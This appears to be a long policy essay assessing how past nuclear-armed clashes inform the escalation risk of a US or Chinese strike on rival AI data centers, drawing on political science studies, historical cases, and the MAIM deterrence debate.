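A selection effect is a bias that arises when the cases we can observe are not a random sample of those that could have occurred. Leaders create one when they start only the clashes they expect to be able to contain.

If 80 of 100 possible clashes carried a 1 percent risk of nuclear use and the other 20 carried a 20 percent risk, the average risk would be 4.8 percent. But if leaders could tell the two kinds apart and started only the safer ones, the historical record would suggest a risk of 1 percent. A government considering one of the more dangerous clashes would face a 20 percent risk, which is 20 times the risk suggested by the record and about four times the average.

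Real leaders make mistakes. If they started five of the dangerous clashes along with all 80 safer ones, the average risk of the clashes that happened would be about 2.1 percent, which is closer to the overall average but still less than half of it. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* gives reasons to expect such mistakes. It lists overconfidence among four biases that affect leaders' decisions, and argues that authoritarian leaders are freer than others to act on them. So leaders have probably avoided enough dangerous clashes to make the record look safer than it should, but they are unlikely to have avoided all of them.

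Leaders also choose how hard to fight. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, summarize a model by the political scientist Robert Powell in which a challenger decides how much conventional force to use. More force improves its chances if the fighting stays limited, but also makes nuclear escalation more likely. A challenger in this model will often use less force than it has, and an observer who sees only the result may conclude that conventional attacks are safe. That conclusion would be wrong for an attacker that needed much more force to achieve its aim.

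The nuclear balance may also affect which clashes occur. Robert Trager's *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* uses a formal model to show that conventional war becomes much less likely when one side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. If governments behave this way, they fight mostly when the nuclear balance is stable, so past clashes provide little evidence about fighting when it is unstable.

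### Fearon on deterrence and determined attackers

In *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (2002), the political scientist James Fearon showed how badly selection can mislead scholars who study crises. He examined a dispute over whether threats to defend an ally work. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett had counted 58 crises in which a state made such a threat, and judged that the threat worked in 34. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein accepted only 10 of these cases as real tests of deterrence, and found at most two successes.

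The two teams thought they disagreed about how to read the historical evidence, but Fearon argued that they had overlooked the decision to start a crisis. A state that expects its opponent to fight will challenge it only if it cares a great deal about the issue, so a threat it already anticipated is unlikely to make it back down. A state that expects no resistance may challenge its opponent hoping for an easy gain, and even a doubtful threat can make it stop. In a sample of crises, therefore, the most credible threats should fail most often. Lebow and Stein had removed the cases with doubtful threats, which left them with the most determined challengers.

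Fearon compared two German decisions. In 1903 Germany used gunboats to press Venezuela to pay its debts, expecting the United States to stay out. When an American fleet gathered nearby, Germany agreed to arbitration. In July 1914 German leaders backed Austria against Serbia, knowing that Russia might well fight. Russia's preparations for war convinced them that it would, but they went ahead.

Fearon's argument matters for a strike on a strategic asset because everyone would expect the victim to retaliate. Only a government that cared enough to accept retaliation would order the strike, so the victim's threats would probably have less effect on it than similar threats had on governments in past clashes. Because of selection, the record of past clashes would then contain too few of the most dangerous attacks and too few of the attackers who are hardest to stop.

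### Strikes that governments considered and rejected

The record of limited clashes omits attacks that governments seriously considered but never carried out. In the 1980s India reportedly considered bombing Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad. Israel had destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in an air raid in June 1981, and the American press reported in 1982 that Indian officers had prepared a plan for a similar raid. More reports followed in 1984. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi never ordered the attack. The evidence comes largely from leaked intelligence and later recollections, so it is hard to say how close India came.

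Pakistan could have retaliated against India's own nuclear sites, including the reactors at Trombay on the edge of Bombay. In December 1988 the two countries signed an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Since then they have fought at Kargil and bombed each other's territory, but they still exchange lists of these installations every January.

Counts of limited clashes leave out strikes that were planned but never carried out, and three of these were closer to an attack on a strategic asset than the fight at Galwan was. India did not raid Pakistan's nuclear site at Kahuta in the early 1980s. Pakistan had no usable nuclear weapon then, so the two countries were not yet both nuclear-armed, and India's restraint is more striking because a raid would have been safer than it would be now. The Soviet Union held back from striking China's nuclear sites in 1969, even though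 China could barely have replied with nuclear weapons. In October 1962 President Kennedy's military advisers urged him to bomb the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but he chose a naval blockade.

However, a rejected plan does not prove that the attack would have ended badly. Leaders may have thought it useless, since Pakistan could have rebuilt Kahuta, or they may have exaggerated the danger. American leaders underestimated the danger in Cuba because they did not know that Soviet nuclear weapons were already there. We cannot calculate how risky the rejected attacks would have been, because they never happened. But governments that fought over islands and mountain posts repeatedly declined to bomb the sites their rivals valued most, which is what we would expect if leaders chose the safer clashes.

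### The statistical studies

Political scientists have tried to compensate for the small sample by comparing pairs of nuclear-armed countries with all other pairs of countries. They usually count each pair in each year as one observation, called a dyad-year.

Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, found that disputes and wars are more likely when only one of two states has nuclear weapons. When both have them, war is much less likely, but the two states take more risks in smaller disputes. He concluded that the evidence supports the stability–instability paradox.

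The wars in his data reveal little about whether nuclear weapons prevent war. *Separation and Rare Events* (Beiser-McGrath 2020) reports that the data contain 805 dyad-years in which both states had nuclear weapons, with no wars. The other 455,000 or so dyad-years contain 62 wars. At that rate, 805 dyad-years would produce about 0.1 wars on average, so zero is the most likely result even if nuclear weapons make no difference.

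Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller reanalyzed Rauchhaus's study in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015). According to their earlier summary of this work (Bell and Miller 2013), they reproduced the original results from Rauchhaus's data and code, then found a computational error that had exaggerated the deterrent effect of nuclear weapons several million times. When they used methods they considered more suitable, pairs of nuclear-armed states were not significantly less likely to go to war than non-nuclear pairs. They also did not seem more likely to fight at low levels, after accounting for how often the two states had fought before they acquired nuclear weapons. These results are evidence against both halves of the paradox.

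Bell and Miller also note that nuclear-armed states have other reasons to avoid war with each other. Conventional war between great powers is very destructive, and most of these states are not neighbors. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* adds that during the Cold War both alliances spent heavily to prepare for a conventional assault, because neither expected the other to show restraint. Some of the peace that scholars credit to nuclear weapons may therefore be due to distance and large armies.

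### One disputed war

Rauchhaus's data include no wars between nuclear-armed states, so he does not count Kargil as a war. Bell and Miller began with the same data and do not mention Kargil in their summary. Bailo and Goldsmith treat Kargil as a war with at least 1,000 deaths, citing the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which keeps a widely used record of armed conflicts.

If Kargil counts as a war, nuclear-armed pairs fought one war in 805 dyad-years, about nine times the rate of all other pairs. Whether it passed the usual threshold of 1,000 battle deaths depends on how many Pakistanis died, which nobody outside Pakistan's army knows with much confidence. The disputed death toll from this one conflict can therefore determine whether nuclear-armed pairs appear more or less prone to war than other pairs.

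The choice of statistical method can have a similar effect. When one category contains no wars, ordinary models fail to give a finite estimate, so many researchers use a correction that, in the simplest case, adds half an observation to each category. Beiser-McGrath shows that this makes war appear several times *more* common among nuclear-armed pairs, although the data contain no such war. He recommends a different correction that avoids this reversal. Neither correction supplies the missing observations, so the result still depends heavily on the researcher's initial assumptions.

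### Newer studies

Bailo and Goldsmith argue that comparing India and Pakistan with every other pair of countries makes little sense, because pairs such as Tanzania and Turkey have no reason to fight. Their data cover 44 nuclear-armed pairs from 1954 to 2010, and 25 of these never had a militarized dispute while both countries were nuclear-armed. India and Pakistan had by far the most conflict, so any general finding depends heavily on these two countries.

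They instead used synthetic control, a method that builds an artificial comparison case from several real ones. They looked for a weighted mix of other country pairs that resembled India and Pakistan's history of conflict before 1990, the year they give for Pakistan's first nuclear capability. The best mix was 56.5 percent Egypt and Israel and 32.4 percent Greece and Turkey, with Nicaragua and Costa Rica making up most of the rest. They then compared India and Pakistan after 1990 with this artificial pair, which represents what might have happened without a Pakistani bomb.

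Conflict between India and Pakistan rose well above the level of the artificial pair used for comparison, as the paradox predicts. Conflict between China and India did not rise after 1988, which the study treats as the year India acquired nuclear weapons. Conflict between North Korea and the United States after 2006 was lower than in the artificial pair, though there were only four years of data. The paradox therefore held in one of the three pairs, India and Pakistan, whose history had made it popular among scholars.

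The method has weaknesses. Greece and Turkey are a doubtful substitute for a non-nuclear India and Pakistan. The data end before Galwan, Balakot and the strikes of May 2025. Every war with at least 1,000 deaths in a year also gets the same fatality score, so Kargil scores as high as the far bloodier war of 1971.

Other studies also disagree. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear weapons as shields*, examined all international crises from 1945 to 2000 and adjusted for two possible selection effects. They found that opponents of nuclear-armed states hold back from violence, but that nuclear weapons have little effect on how often crises occur. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* reanalyzes Bell and Miller's data and finds robust evidence of deterrence, but only weak evidence that nuclear weapons make their owners bolder. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (2026) attributes the mixed results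 to studies leaving out indirect conflicts, which it treats as a distinct form of limited conflict.

Even if these scholars agreed, their work would not show how likely a particular attack is to escalate after it has begun, which is what a planner needs to know. The scholars mostly measure how often countries fight, and none of these studies sorts attacks by the value of what they destroyed.

### The argument from luck

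Benoît Pelopidas, a French political scientist, argues in *The unbearable lightness of luck* that overconfidence in our ability to control nuclear weapons is dangerous. He reviews research on the limits of prediction and control in nuclear crises and identifies three failures to learn from those crises. His argument applies to any government that treats a good outcome as proof that it was in control.

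A clash can stay limited because of luck rather than leaders' control. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one officer on board, the exhausted captain ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo before his colleagues calmed him down. Historians dispute this account, but if it is even partly true, a conversation that neither Kennedy nor the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev knew about prevented nuclear use that day. Similarly, the low death toll at Balakot probably depended on a mistake in the targeting data.

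Bad luck matters too, as the unexpectedly high death toll at Pulwama shows. A claim that good luck prevented a worse outcome is convincing only when someone can name the event that could have gone differently and explain why leaders could not have corrected it, since a worse ending can be imagined for any crisis. The submarine incident meets this standard if the officer's account is right, because a nuclear explosion among American ships would have been very hard to undo.

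A clash with a 10 percent risk of disaster will end without one nine times out of ten, so a quiet outcome is consistent with that estimate. Because luck may explain the outcome, it is weaker evidence that the crisis was managed skillfully. A government that believes it contained the last crisis by skill may attempt something more dangerous, and to contain that it will need either the same luck or more skill than it has.

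### What detailed evidence adds to a count

The best reply to this is that historians know much more about these clashes than how they ended. Orders, interviews and intelligence records can show why leaders stopped and how close they came to going further.

Andrew Bennett, writing about case studies of nuclear risk, proposes comparing crises in which leaders came close to using nuclear weapons with crises in which they could have seriously considered it but did not. The comparison could show what makes nuclear use more likely, even if nobody used a weapon in any of these crises. Secrecy hides some close calls, so Bennett expects the known cases to give only a lower bound on the risk.

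Cases also differ in severity. Martin Hellman, who wants to apply reactor safety methods to nuclear deterrence, notes that crises vary on a continuous scale, unlike a cooling pump, which either works or fails. The strikes on air bases in May 2025 were far more severe than anything India did at Kargil, so they are better evidence of restraint under heavy attack. Counting the six cases equally would ignore this difference.

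Detailed evidence from Kargil shows that India's order not to cross the Line of Control held even while its army was struggling, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Conditional restraint* also recounts, but scholars still disagree about why. Kapur's explanation is that India wanted foreign support. Sumit Ganguly doubts this because the Indian public was angry and an election was near, and he infers that fear of Pakistan's nuclear weapons held India back. Bailo and Goldsmith think the available evidence cannot decide between the two explanations. The reasons for Pakistan's behavior are just as uncertain, and War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan* disputes the common view that the bomb encouraged the Kargil operation at all.

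Clashes can also be studied for nuclear alarms, which fall between peace and nuclear use. There were alarms in 1969, 1999 and 2019, and possibly a fourth in May 2025. They seem to be common when nuclear-armed states fight, which a count of how clashes ended would not show. But counting the possible fourth, four alarms without nuclear use are compatible with a risk of up to 53 percent per alarm, by the same formula as before. Detailed evidence therefore improves the estimate of how often a clash becomes dangerous much more than the estimate of how often a dangerous clash leads to nuclear use.

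### A type of target with no precedent

Past clashes are most informative about behavior that recurs across them. In several clashes, involving different countries and different kinds of target, officers misread signals and acted on standing orders. Leaders also repeatedly looked for ways to stop the fighting. Planners can learn from these patterns because they would probably recur in a conflict over data centers.

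Past clashes are much weaker evidence of how large a loss a government will tolerate, because this depends on what the attacker destroys. The danger of escalation could rise steadily with the damage, or it could jump when an attack reaches something the victim believes it cannot do without. Past clashes cannot show which is true, because no nuclear-armed state has attacked such a target in another. Ranking those clashes by severity and extending the trend to an attack on a rival's leading AI facilities therefore assumes a steady rise.

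Evidence about a new type of target has to come from sources other than past clashes, such as what governments say about their data centers, how officials behave in scenario exercises, and how Russia has responded to Ukraine's attacks on Yandex. All of this evidence is indirect, and officials in an exercise know that no one will die. Analysts who agree about every event from Zhenbao to Nur Khan could still disagree about whether a government would react to a bombed data center as Pakistan reacted to its damaged air bases, or as China said it would react to an attack on its nuclear sites.

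## How a US–China strike on AI data centers would differ

India attacked nine sites on the first night of the May 2025 fighting and at least eleven on the last. To delay an American or Chinese AI program by years, an attacker would probably have to destroy several dozen sites, most of them deep inside the rival's undisputed territory. People who think the danger is manageable have responded to each such difference, some more convincingly than others.

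### Several dozen targets for a few years' delay

The figure of several dozen comes from a computer model by a researcher whom Oscar Delaney mentored. The researcher started with a forecast of how much AI compute the United States and China will have, and an estimate of how fast better software makes each chip more useful. In the model, China has 9 percent of the world's compute by the time of the strike. The researcher then removed part of one country's compute and calculated how much later that country would reach superintelligence.

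Destroying 50 to 90 percent of a country's existing compute did little to delay superintelligence. On current trends, each year's new chips add more computing power than the previous year's did, so a country that kept building would soon make up the loss. Attacks on chip factories caused a peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only if they came before the defender had installed most of the chips it needed. An attacker could also hit data centers and factories together, or keep bombing new data centers as they opened. If the attack came in the last year before superintelligence, none of these campaigns delayed it by more than about three years.

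The defender could also recover much of the lost time. The researcher tested a case in which a government gave its leading AI company nine-tenths of the surviving compute, for research only. This nearly cancelled the effect of a combined attack on data centers and factories. After an attack on factories alone, the leading company could have more compute than it would have had in peacetime.

These results depend on forecasts that could easily be wrong. The model may understate the delay because it counts only harm to compute and assumes that the victim keeps building at full speed. Investors and insurers might refuse to back new data centers after a foreign air force had shown it could bomb them. The model may also overstate the delay because it assumes that the attacker destroys all the compute it targets, whereas India apparently missed with all its bombs at Balakot.

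If the model is even roughly right, it would be hard to make a strike both effective and recognizably limited. An attack on a handful of data centers could plausibly look limited, but it would achieve little. An attack on several dozen might cause a delay, but the victim would have trouble telling it from the start of a general war. China would face a further difficulty if it attacked the chip supply, because many of the factories that serve American companies are in Taiwan.

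One reply is that a small strike could serve as a warning. The attacker would destroy one or two sites, offer talks and threaten to strike again. If the rival agreed to slow its program, the attacker would not need to stop it by force. This is possible, but the strike's purpose would then be to pressure the rival into an agreement rather than to disable its program. Soviet threats in 1969 brought China into talks but did not make it give up its nuclear weapons.

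The researcher also thinks a Chinese strike would be almost infeasible, because America has many more targets and China's military is less able to fight far from home. China has the stronger motive to strike because it is behind in AI, but if the researcher is right, it is also less able to do so.

### The victim's stakes and the claim of self-defense

A government that believes AI will decide which countries are powerful has more reason to fight over its data centers than Pakistan had to fight over a militant group's school. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" in a RAND commentary. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, written partly in reply, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one, and that a rival who disrupts its project is defending itself and trying to preserve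 a balance of power. They still expect governments to accept such disruption once they understand what superintelligence could do.

Self-defense may be a good moral argument for a strike, but the strike stays limited only if the country attacked also accepts that argument. India called its attack on Balakot preemptive and said it was not directed at Pakistan's military. Pakistan rejected that description and sent its own jets the next day. Either side can also claim self-defense. TechRadar asked whether China would then be justified in bombing American data centers to preserve itself, and the argument doesn't rule this out.

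Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. Those efforts show that governments do carry out preventive attacks, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. They also stress that MAIM, unlike mutual assured destruction, does not depend on the threat of retaliation, because states sabotage a dangerous project before it succeeds. This explains why a state would attack, but not how a nuclear-armed victim would respond.

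Their better reply, which Delaney also makes, is that sabotage would begin with small steps and leave time to negotiate. The amount of time depends on how quickly superintelligence could emerge once AI systems do AI research without human help. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months to years. David Abecassis, one of their critics, argues that it could take days or weeks, which is too short for a gradual series of warnings. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that inspections and other transparency measures would let states set an earlier threshold for acting.

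Some analysts doubt that the stakes are as high as either side of this debate assumes. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* points out that AI development has no finish line, and that America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. It also puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from earlier estimates of 12 to 14. Rodriguez, who interviewed Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani about AI and nuclear deterrence, summarizes their view that even a country far ahead in AI could not impose its will on a rival able to retaliate with nuclear weapons. It would have to be nearly certain that it could disarm the rival, and it could not rehearse such an attack on the real target.

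If these analysts are right, a country that lost its data centers would still be safe from conquest and would have less reason to fight on, but its rival would also have had little reason to bomb them. A government that ordered the strike would presumably have rejected the analysts' view. The strike might then persuade the victim to reject it too, because it would be strong evidence that the rival considered the data centers very valuable.

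### Whether the threat would slow anyone down

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also doubt that the threat of a strike would work, because a state that halted its AI program to avoid an attack would lose about as much as it would from the attack itself. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even if the rival continues its program. The rival would have to spend money on protection, and it might avoid the development methods most likely to provoke sabotage. If it ignored every warning, other states would have confirmation of its intentions and could consider "sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja do not specify those steps, although a government would then have to decide whether to use missiles.

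The attacker would also need to know how close the rival was to superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than supporters of MAIM admit. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* makes the same point, using as examples the surprises of the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 and the cheap, capable models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. At Kargil, India was slow to understand what it faced, but it could eventually count Pakistani soldiers on its own mountains, whereas nobody can count progress toward superintelligence that way. A government that struck on bad intelligence might bomb a program that the victim knew was years from success.

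Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous but say the danger comes from the race to build superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They are right that the race would cause fear and misjudgment even without MAIM, but a government that misjudges its rival does much less harm if it has no plan to attack.

RAND's game-theory paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* suggests that both sides could end up sabotaging each other even if neither wants that outcome. Its simplest version is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by sabotaging the other whatever the other does. Both therefore choose sabotage, although mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Adding powerful new weapons or the possibility of a preemptive strike makes the competition worse. The payoffs are assumptions, so the paper cannot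 show what real governments will do, but it gives a reason to doubt that sabotage would settle into a stable balance by itself.

Mazarr has since proposed, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, replacing threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller likewise want the United States to prepare to withstand whatever happens on the way to AGI, without trying to limit how fast anyone gets there. The usual objection is that rivals will not restrain themselves without pressure. Hendrycks and Khoja think fear of sabotage would make governments accept inspections. That may be true of milder sabotage, but it is a weak argument for missile strikes, which could end the talks that inspections require.

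### Missiles without a disputed border

The United States and China have opposing interests over Taiwan and the South China Sea, but their leading data centers are in territory that neither disputes. Unlike the fighting at Kargil, a strike on these data centers would leave no troops to withdraw and no line to restore.

India's attacks on mainland Pakistan in 2019 and 2025 are a counterexample, since both conflicts stopped without a return to any line. But India and Pakistan are neighbors and can hit each other with many conventional weapons, while China has few that can reach the continental United States. Its intercontinental missiles carry nuclear warheads, and the Pentagon has said only that China may be exploring conventionally armed versions. If China fired one at a data center, American officers would have about half an hour to decide whether it was nuclear, with no way to see the warhead.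 The target could add to the confusion, because much of the world's largest concentration of data centers, in Northern Virginia, is about 50 kilometers from the White House.

The United States has more choice because it could fire conventional cruise missiles from ships, submarines or bombers. China has seen it use such weapons in many wars, which makes an American strike easier to recognize as conventional, although the B-2 and B-52 bombers can also carry nuclear weapons.

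### American and Chinese nuclear policy

The United States has never promised to use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack. In its 2018 nuclear policy review, the first Trump administration said it might consider using them after "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", including attacks on civilian infrastructure. The Biden administration changed the wording in 2022 but kept the option for a narrow range of non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects, and said the bar for nuclear use was very high.

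A missile strike on America's leading AI sites might fall within the 2018 wording, but the policy is deliberately vague and meant mainly to deter. A president could also respond with conventional weapons, and would have strong reason to do so against a country able to destroy American cities. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a threat can deter without a precise red line, and they cite American generals who have suggested a nuclear reply to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack. The same example should worry anyone planning a limited strike, because the attacker would not know in advance how much damage would provoke a nuclear reply.

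China's stated policy is stricter. Since its first nuclear test in 1964, it has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, at any time or under any circumstances. That promise would still apply after a conventional attack on data centers. In 1969, China threatened to answer a raid on its nuclear sites with a people's war, not with its few nuclear weapons.

American officials doubt that China would keep its promise not to use nuclear weapons first in every case. The Pentagon has said in its annual reports that China would probably consider a nuclear strike after a conventional attack that threatened its nuclear forces or their command system, or that had effects close to those of a nuclear strike. The Pentagon is a rival's military and assumes the worst, but some Chinese military writings have also discussed lowering the nuclear threshold under heavy conventional attack. An attack on data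 centers alone would probably not meet either of the Pentagon's conditions, but the attack might extend to other targets, or China might believe that it had.

Caitlin Talmadge argued in *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017) that an American conventional campaign could damage China's nuclear forces while attacking its submarines, missiles, air defenses and command posts. Chinese leaders might then conclude that Washington was trying to disarm them. James Acton described a related problem in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018). Countries use many of the same satellites, radars and communications links for both conventional and nuclear operations. If an attacker disables one of these to win a conventional battle, the victim may mistake this for preparation for a nuclear first strike.

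Dennis Blair answered that planners can identify nuclear targets and avoid them. Avoiding them is easier when striking data centers than in a war over Taiwan, because data centers don't launch missiles. An attacker using a few cruise missiles might hit nothing but the data centers. But American forces would probably have to suppress air defenses and blind radars before they could hit several dozen sites across China, some far inland. The attack would then begin to look like the campaign that worried Talmadge.

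Geography would make it harder for China to tell a strike on its data centers from an attack on its nuclear forces. China has been moving computing to the west and north, where land and power are cheaper, and has built large data center hubs in Inner Mongolia and Gansu. It has also built fields of nuclear missile silos in both regions. The data centers and silos are far apart, but officers watching missiles cross the coast would have to guess which the missiles were heading for.

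Chinese leaders may also have less time than they once did to assess an apparent attack before responding. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon says China is making progress toward an "early warning counterstrike" capability, which would let it launch its missiles before incoming ones explode. The Pentagon also says China test-fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession in December 2024. A Chinese white paper on arms control did not confirm that China seeks such a capability. If it does, Chinese leaders could face the same pressure as leaders in Washington and Moscow, who have long had to consider launching on a warning that might be false.

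### Remote sites and cyberattacks

Delaney lists two ways governments that accept MAIM could make sabotage less dangerous. They could build AI data centers in remote places, away from cities and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be harder to mistake for something else. They could also stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, which is meant to keep out even the most capable states. Rivals could then see what was happening inside an AI project and disrupt it with a cyberattack instead of missiles.

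Moving data centers away from Washington would certainly reduce the risks from missile strikes, but it would do less to separate military from civilian computing, because one building can do both. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) considers it plausible that armed forces will target the data centers that train and run their rivals' military AI, much as they listed airfields and missile silos as targets in the Cold War. It adds that attackers may want to damage civilian industries that depend on AI. A remote site that trained both a weapons system and a medical model would therefore still be a significant target.

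Weak cybersecurity has a more obvious drawback, which is that criminals and smaller states could use the same openings to steal an AI model. Few companies would leave their most valuable property exposed to make a foreign government feel secure. Companies might also manage to close the openings. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that attacks, or the threat of them, could stop a leading country from gaining a large advantage, but accepts that developers may use AI to strengthen their defenses enough to keep that from happening. Nobody yet knows whether AI will help attackers or defenders more.

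Cyberattacks seem less likely to start a war. In survey experiments published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans were less supportive of military retaliation for a cyberattack than for a conventional attack, even when they thought the two did comparable damage. Officials may react differently. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran games in which participants responded to cyberattacks on the United States (report republished by The Republic of Agora, 2025). In one, American intelligence suspected that China was trying to distract Washington from a coming invasion of Taiwan. In another, an Iranian cyberattack breached the Hoover Dam and killed thousands. Asked afterward whether the country was at war, participants disagreed.

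CSIS ran only a few games, and it could not separate the effect of the death toll from the effect of knowing who was responsible. But the disagreement suggests that a large cyberattack might not stay below the level of war. Both of Delaney's measures are also arguments for using something other than bombs. They show how a government could avoid bombing, the riskiest option, but they don't show that bombing would stay limited.

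### The embassy in Belgrade and the collision near Hainan

The nearest case to an American strike on China since both countries acquired nuclear weapons is the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. On the night of 7 May, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, an American B-2 dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the embassy, killing three Chinese journalists and wounding more than 20 people. Washington said the CIA had chosen the building by mistake, thinking it was a Yugoslav military supply agency.

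Many Chinese people did not believe this, and the government never publicly accepted it. Crowds threw stones at the American embassy in Beijing and burned the consul's residence in Chengdu. China suspended military contacts and talks on human rights, and President Jiang Zemin did not take a call from President Clinton for about a week. China did not retaliate with force. Clinton apologized, and the United States paid $4.5 million to the victims and their families and agreed to pay $28 million for the Chinese embassy building. China agreed to pay for the damage to American missions. In November the two governments signed a trade agreement that cleared the way for China to join the World Trade Organization.

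China had good reasons to let the matter drop, since it wanted the trade agreement and had few military options against the United States in 1999. The American explanation also helped, even though Beijing doubted it, because a government that says it made a mistake is not claiming a right to do the same again.

The second case began on 1 April 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about 110 kilometers from Hainan. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died. The American crew of 24 made an emergency landing on the island, and China held them for 11 days. Beijing demanded an apology, but Washington blamed the fighter and refused. The American ambassador eventually signed a letter saying that the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without permission. China could present the letter as an apology, while American officials denied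 that it was one. China then released the crew, and it returned the plane in pieces that July.

These cases offer some encouragement, since the United States and China used diplomacy and money to settle even the American bombing of an embassy that many Chinese considered their country's soil, which killed Chinese citizens. But both settlements depended on the United States saying that it had not meant to do it. An American president who had deliberately bombed Chinese data centers could not say that, and promising never to do it again would defeat the purpose of the strike. Paying for the buildings, as the United States did for the embassy, would hardly satisfy a Chinese government that had lost a chance to lead in AI.

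China is also much stronger than it was in 1999, when it had about 20 nuclear missiles able to reach the continental United States. American intelligence agencies now think it could have 1,000 operational warheads by 2030, according to the Arms Control Association. A larger arsenal might make both governments more careful, but it also makes China's restraint in 1999 a poor guide to what it would accept today.

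### Exercises and reactions

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the most relevant published exercise, a RAND game about the decision to act against a rival's AI program. In each of six runs, participants advised an American president. American intelligence told them that China had begun a $200 billion program to build AGI within 12 months. Later, an American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked the government for support.

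Participants in the game who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. How seriously they considered measures that could destabilize relations with China depended on how large they thought the advantage was. Those who worried more about the technology's safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. The game shows how belief in a decisive advantage could push officials toward a strike and lead them to bypass some of the checks that might prevent it. It did not test how a government would respond after losing its data centers.

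CNAS has recommended an exercise closer to that question. At an online event about his study, Jacob Stokes said that the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures against a Chinese AGI program. Such an exercise would be more useful if the people playing China's leaders knew Chinese politics well and were free to escalate, though Americans would still be guessing at Beijing's response.

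Chinese press coverage gives some idea of how Beijing might describe an attack. Global Times called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and said the implications of such force between nuclear powers needed no elaboration. It noted that Kurt Campbell, later a White House official, had helped to found CNAS, and suggested that the idea could enter official policy. It also cited American analysts who warned that a strike would risk a shooting war. The news site Guancha reported the study under a headline calling the idea extremely reckless, and said it would push technological competition straight toward war.

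State media often use harsher language than Chinese leaders act on, so a newspaper's anger over a think tank's study may not predict how the government would respond to an attack. The commentary does show that some Chinese readers would not see data centers as a small, separate category of target. It also shows why preparing openly for a limited strike would be difficult. Some of the coverage treated even Stokes's proposal for an exercise as advocacy. A leaked plan from the US government could convince Beijing that an attack was coming long before Washington had decided on one.

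### What Delaney's odds imply

Delaney's figure of roughly 25 percent for MAIM slowing AI is the chance that Chinese attacks delay American AI development by six months and the United States also gives way. He puts the chance that China would fear losing its power at 70 percent, and the chance that it would then attack at 60 percent, counting the attacks only if they themselves cause that delay. Together these give a 42 percent chance of the delay, which leaves about 17 percent for the case in which China has seriously damaged the American program and Washington refuses to back down.

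Most of that 17 percent would not involve missiles, since Delaney thinks China is far more likely to use cyberattacks and covert sabotage. He also notes that the steps are connected, because China would be less likely to attack if it expected fierce retaliation. One of his suggestions for governments that prefer an American lead is to promise such retaliation. That might prevent an attack, but if it failed, an American president would have to break a public commitment in order to keep the conflict small.

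Delaney suggests that the United States might make concessions because the public would care more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominating the world through AI, and because China might offer to slow its own program in return. But Americans might refuse if they thought China was bluffing, as it has often issued final warnings without acting on them, or if they saw any concession as weakness. If the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan, he thinks attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish, and a strike on data centers would further escalate a war that was no longer small.
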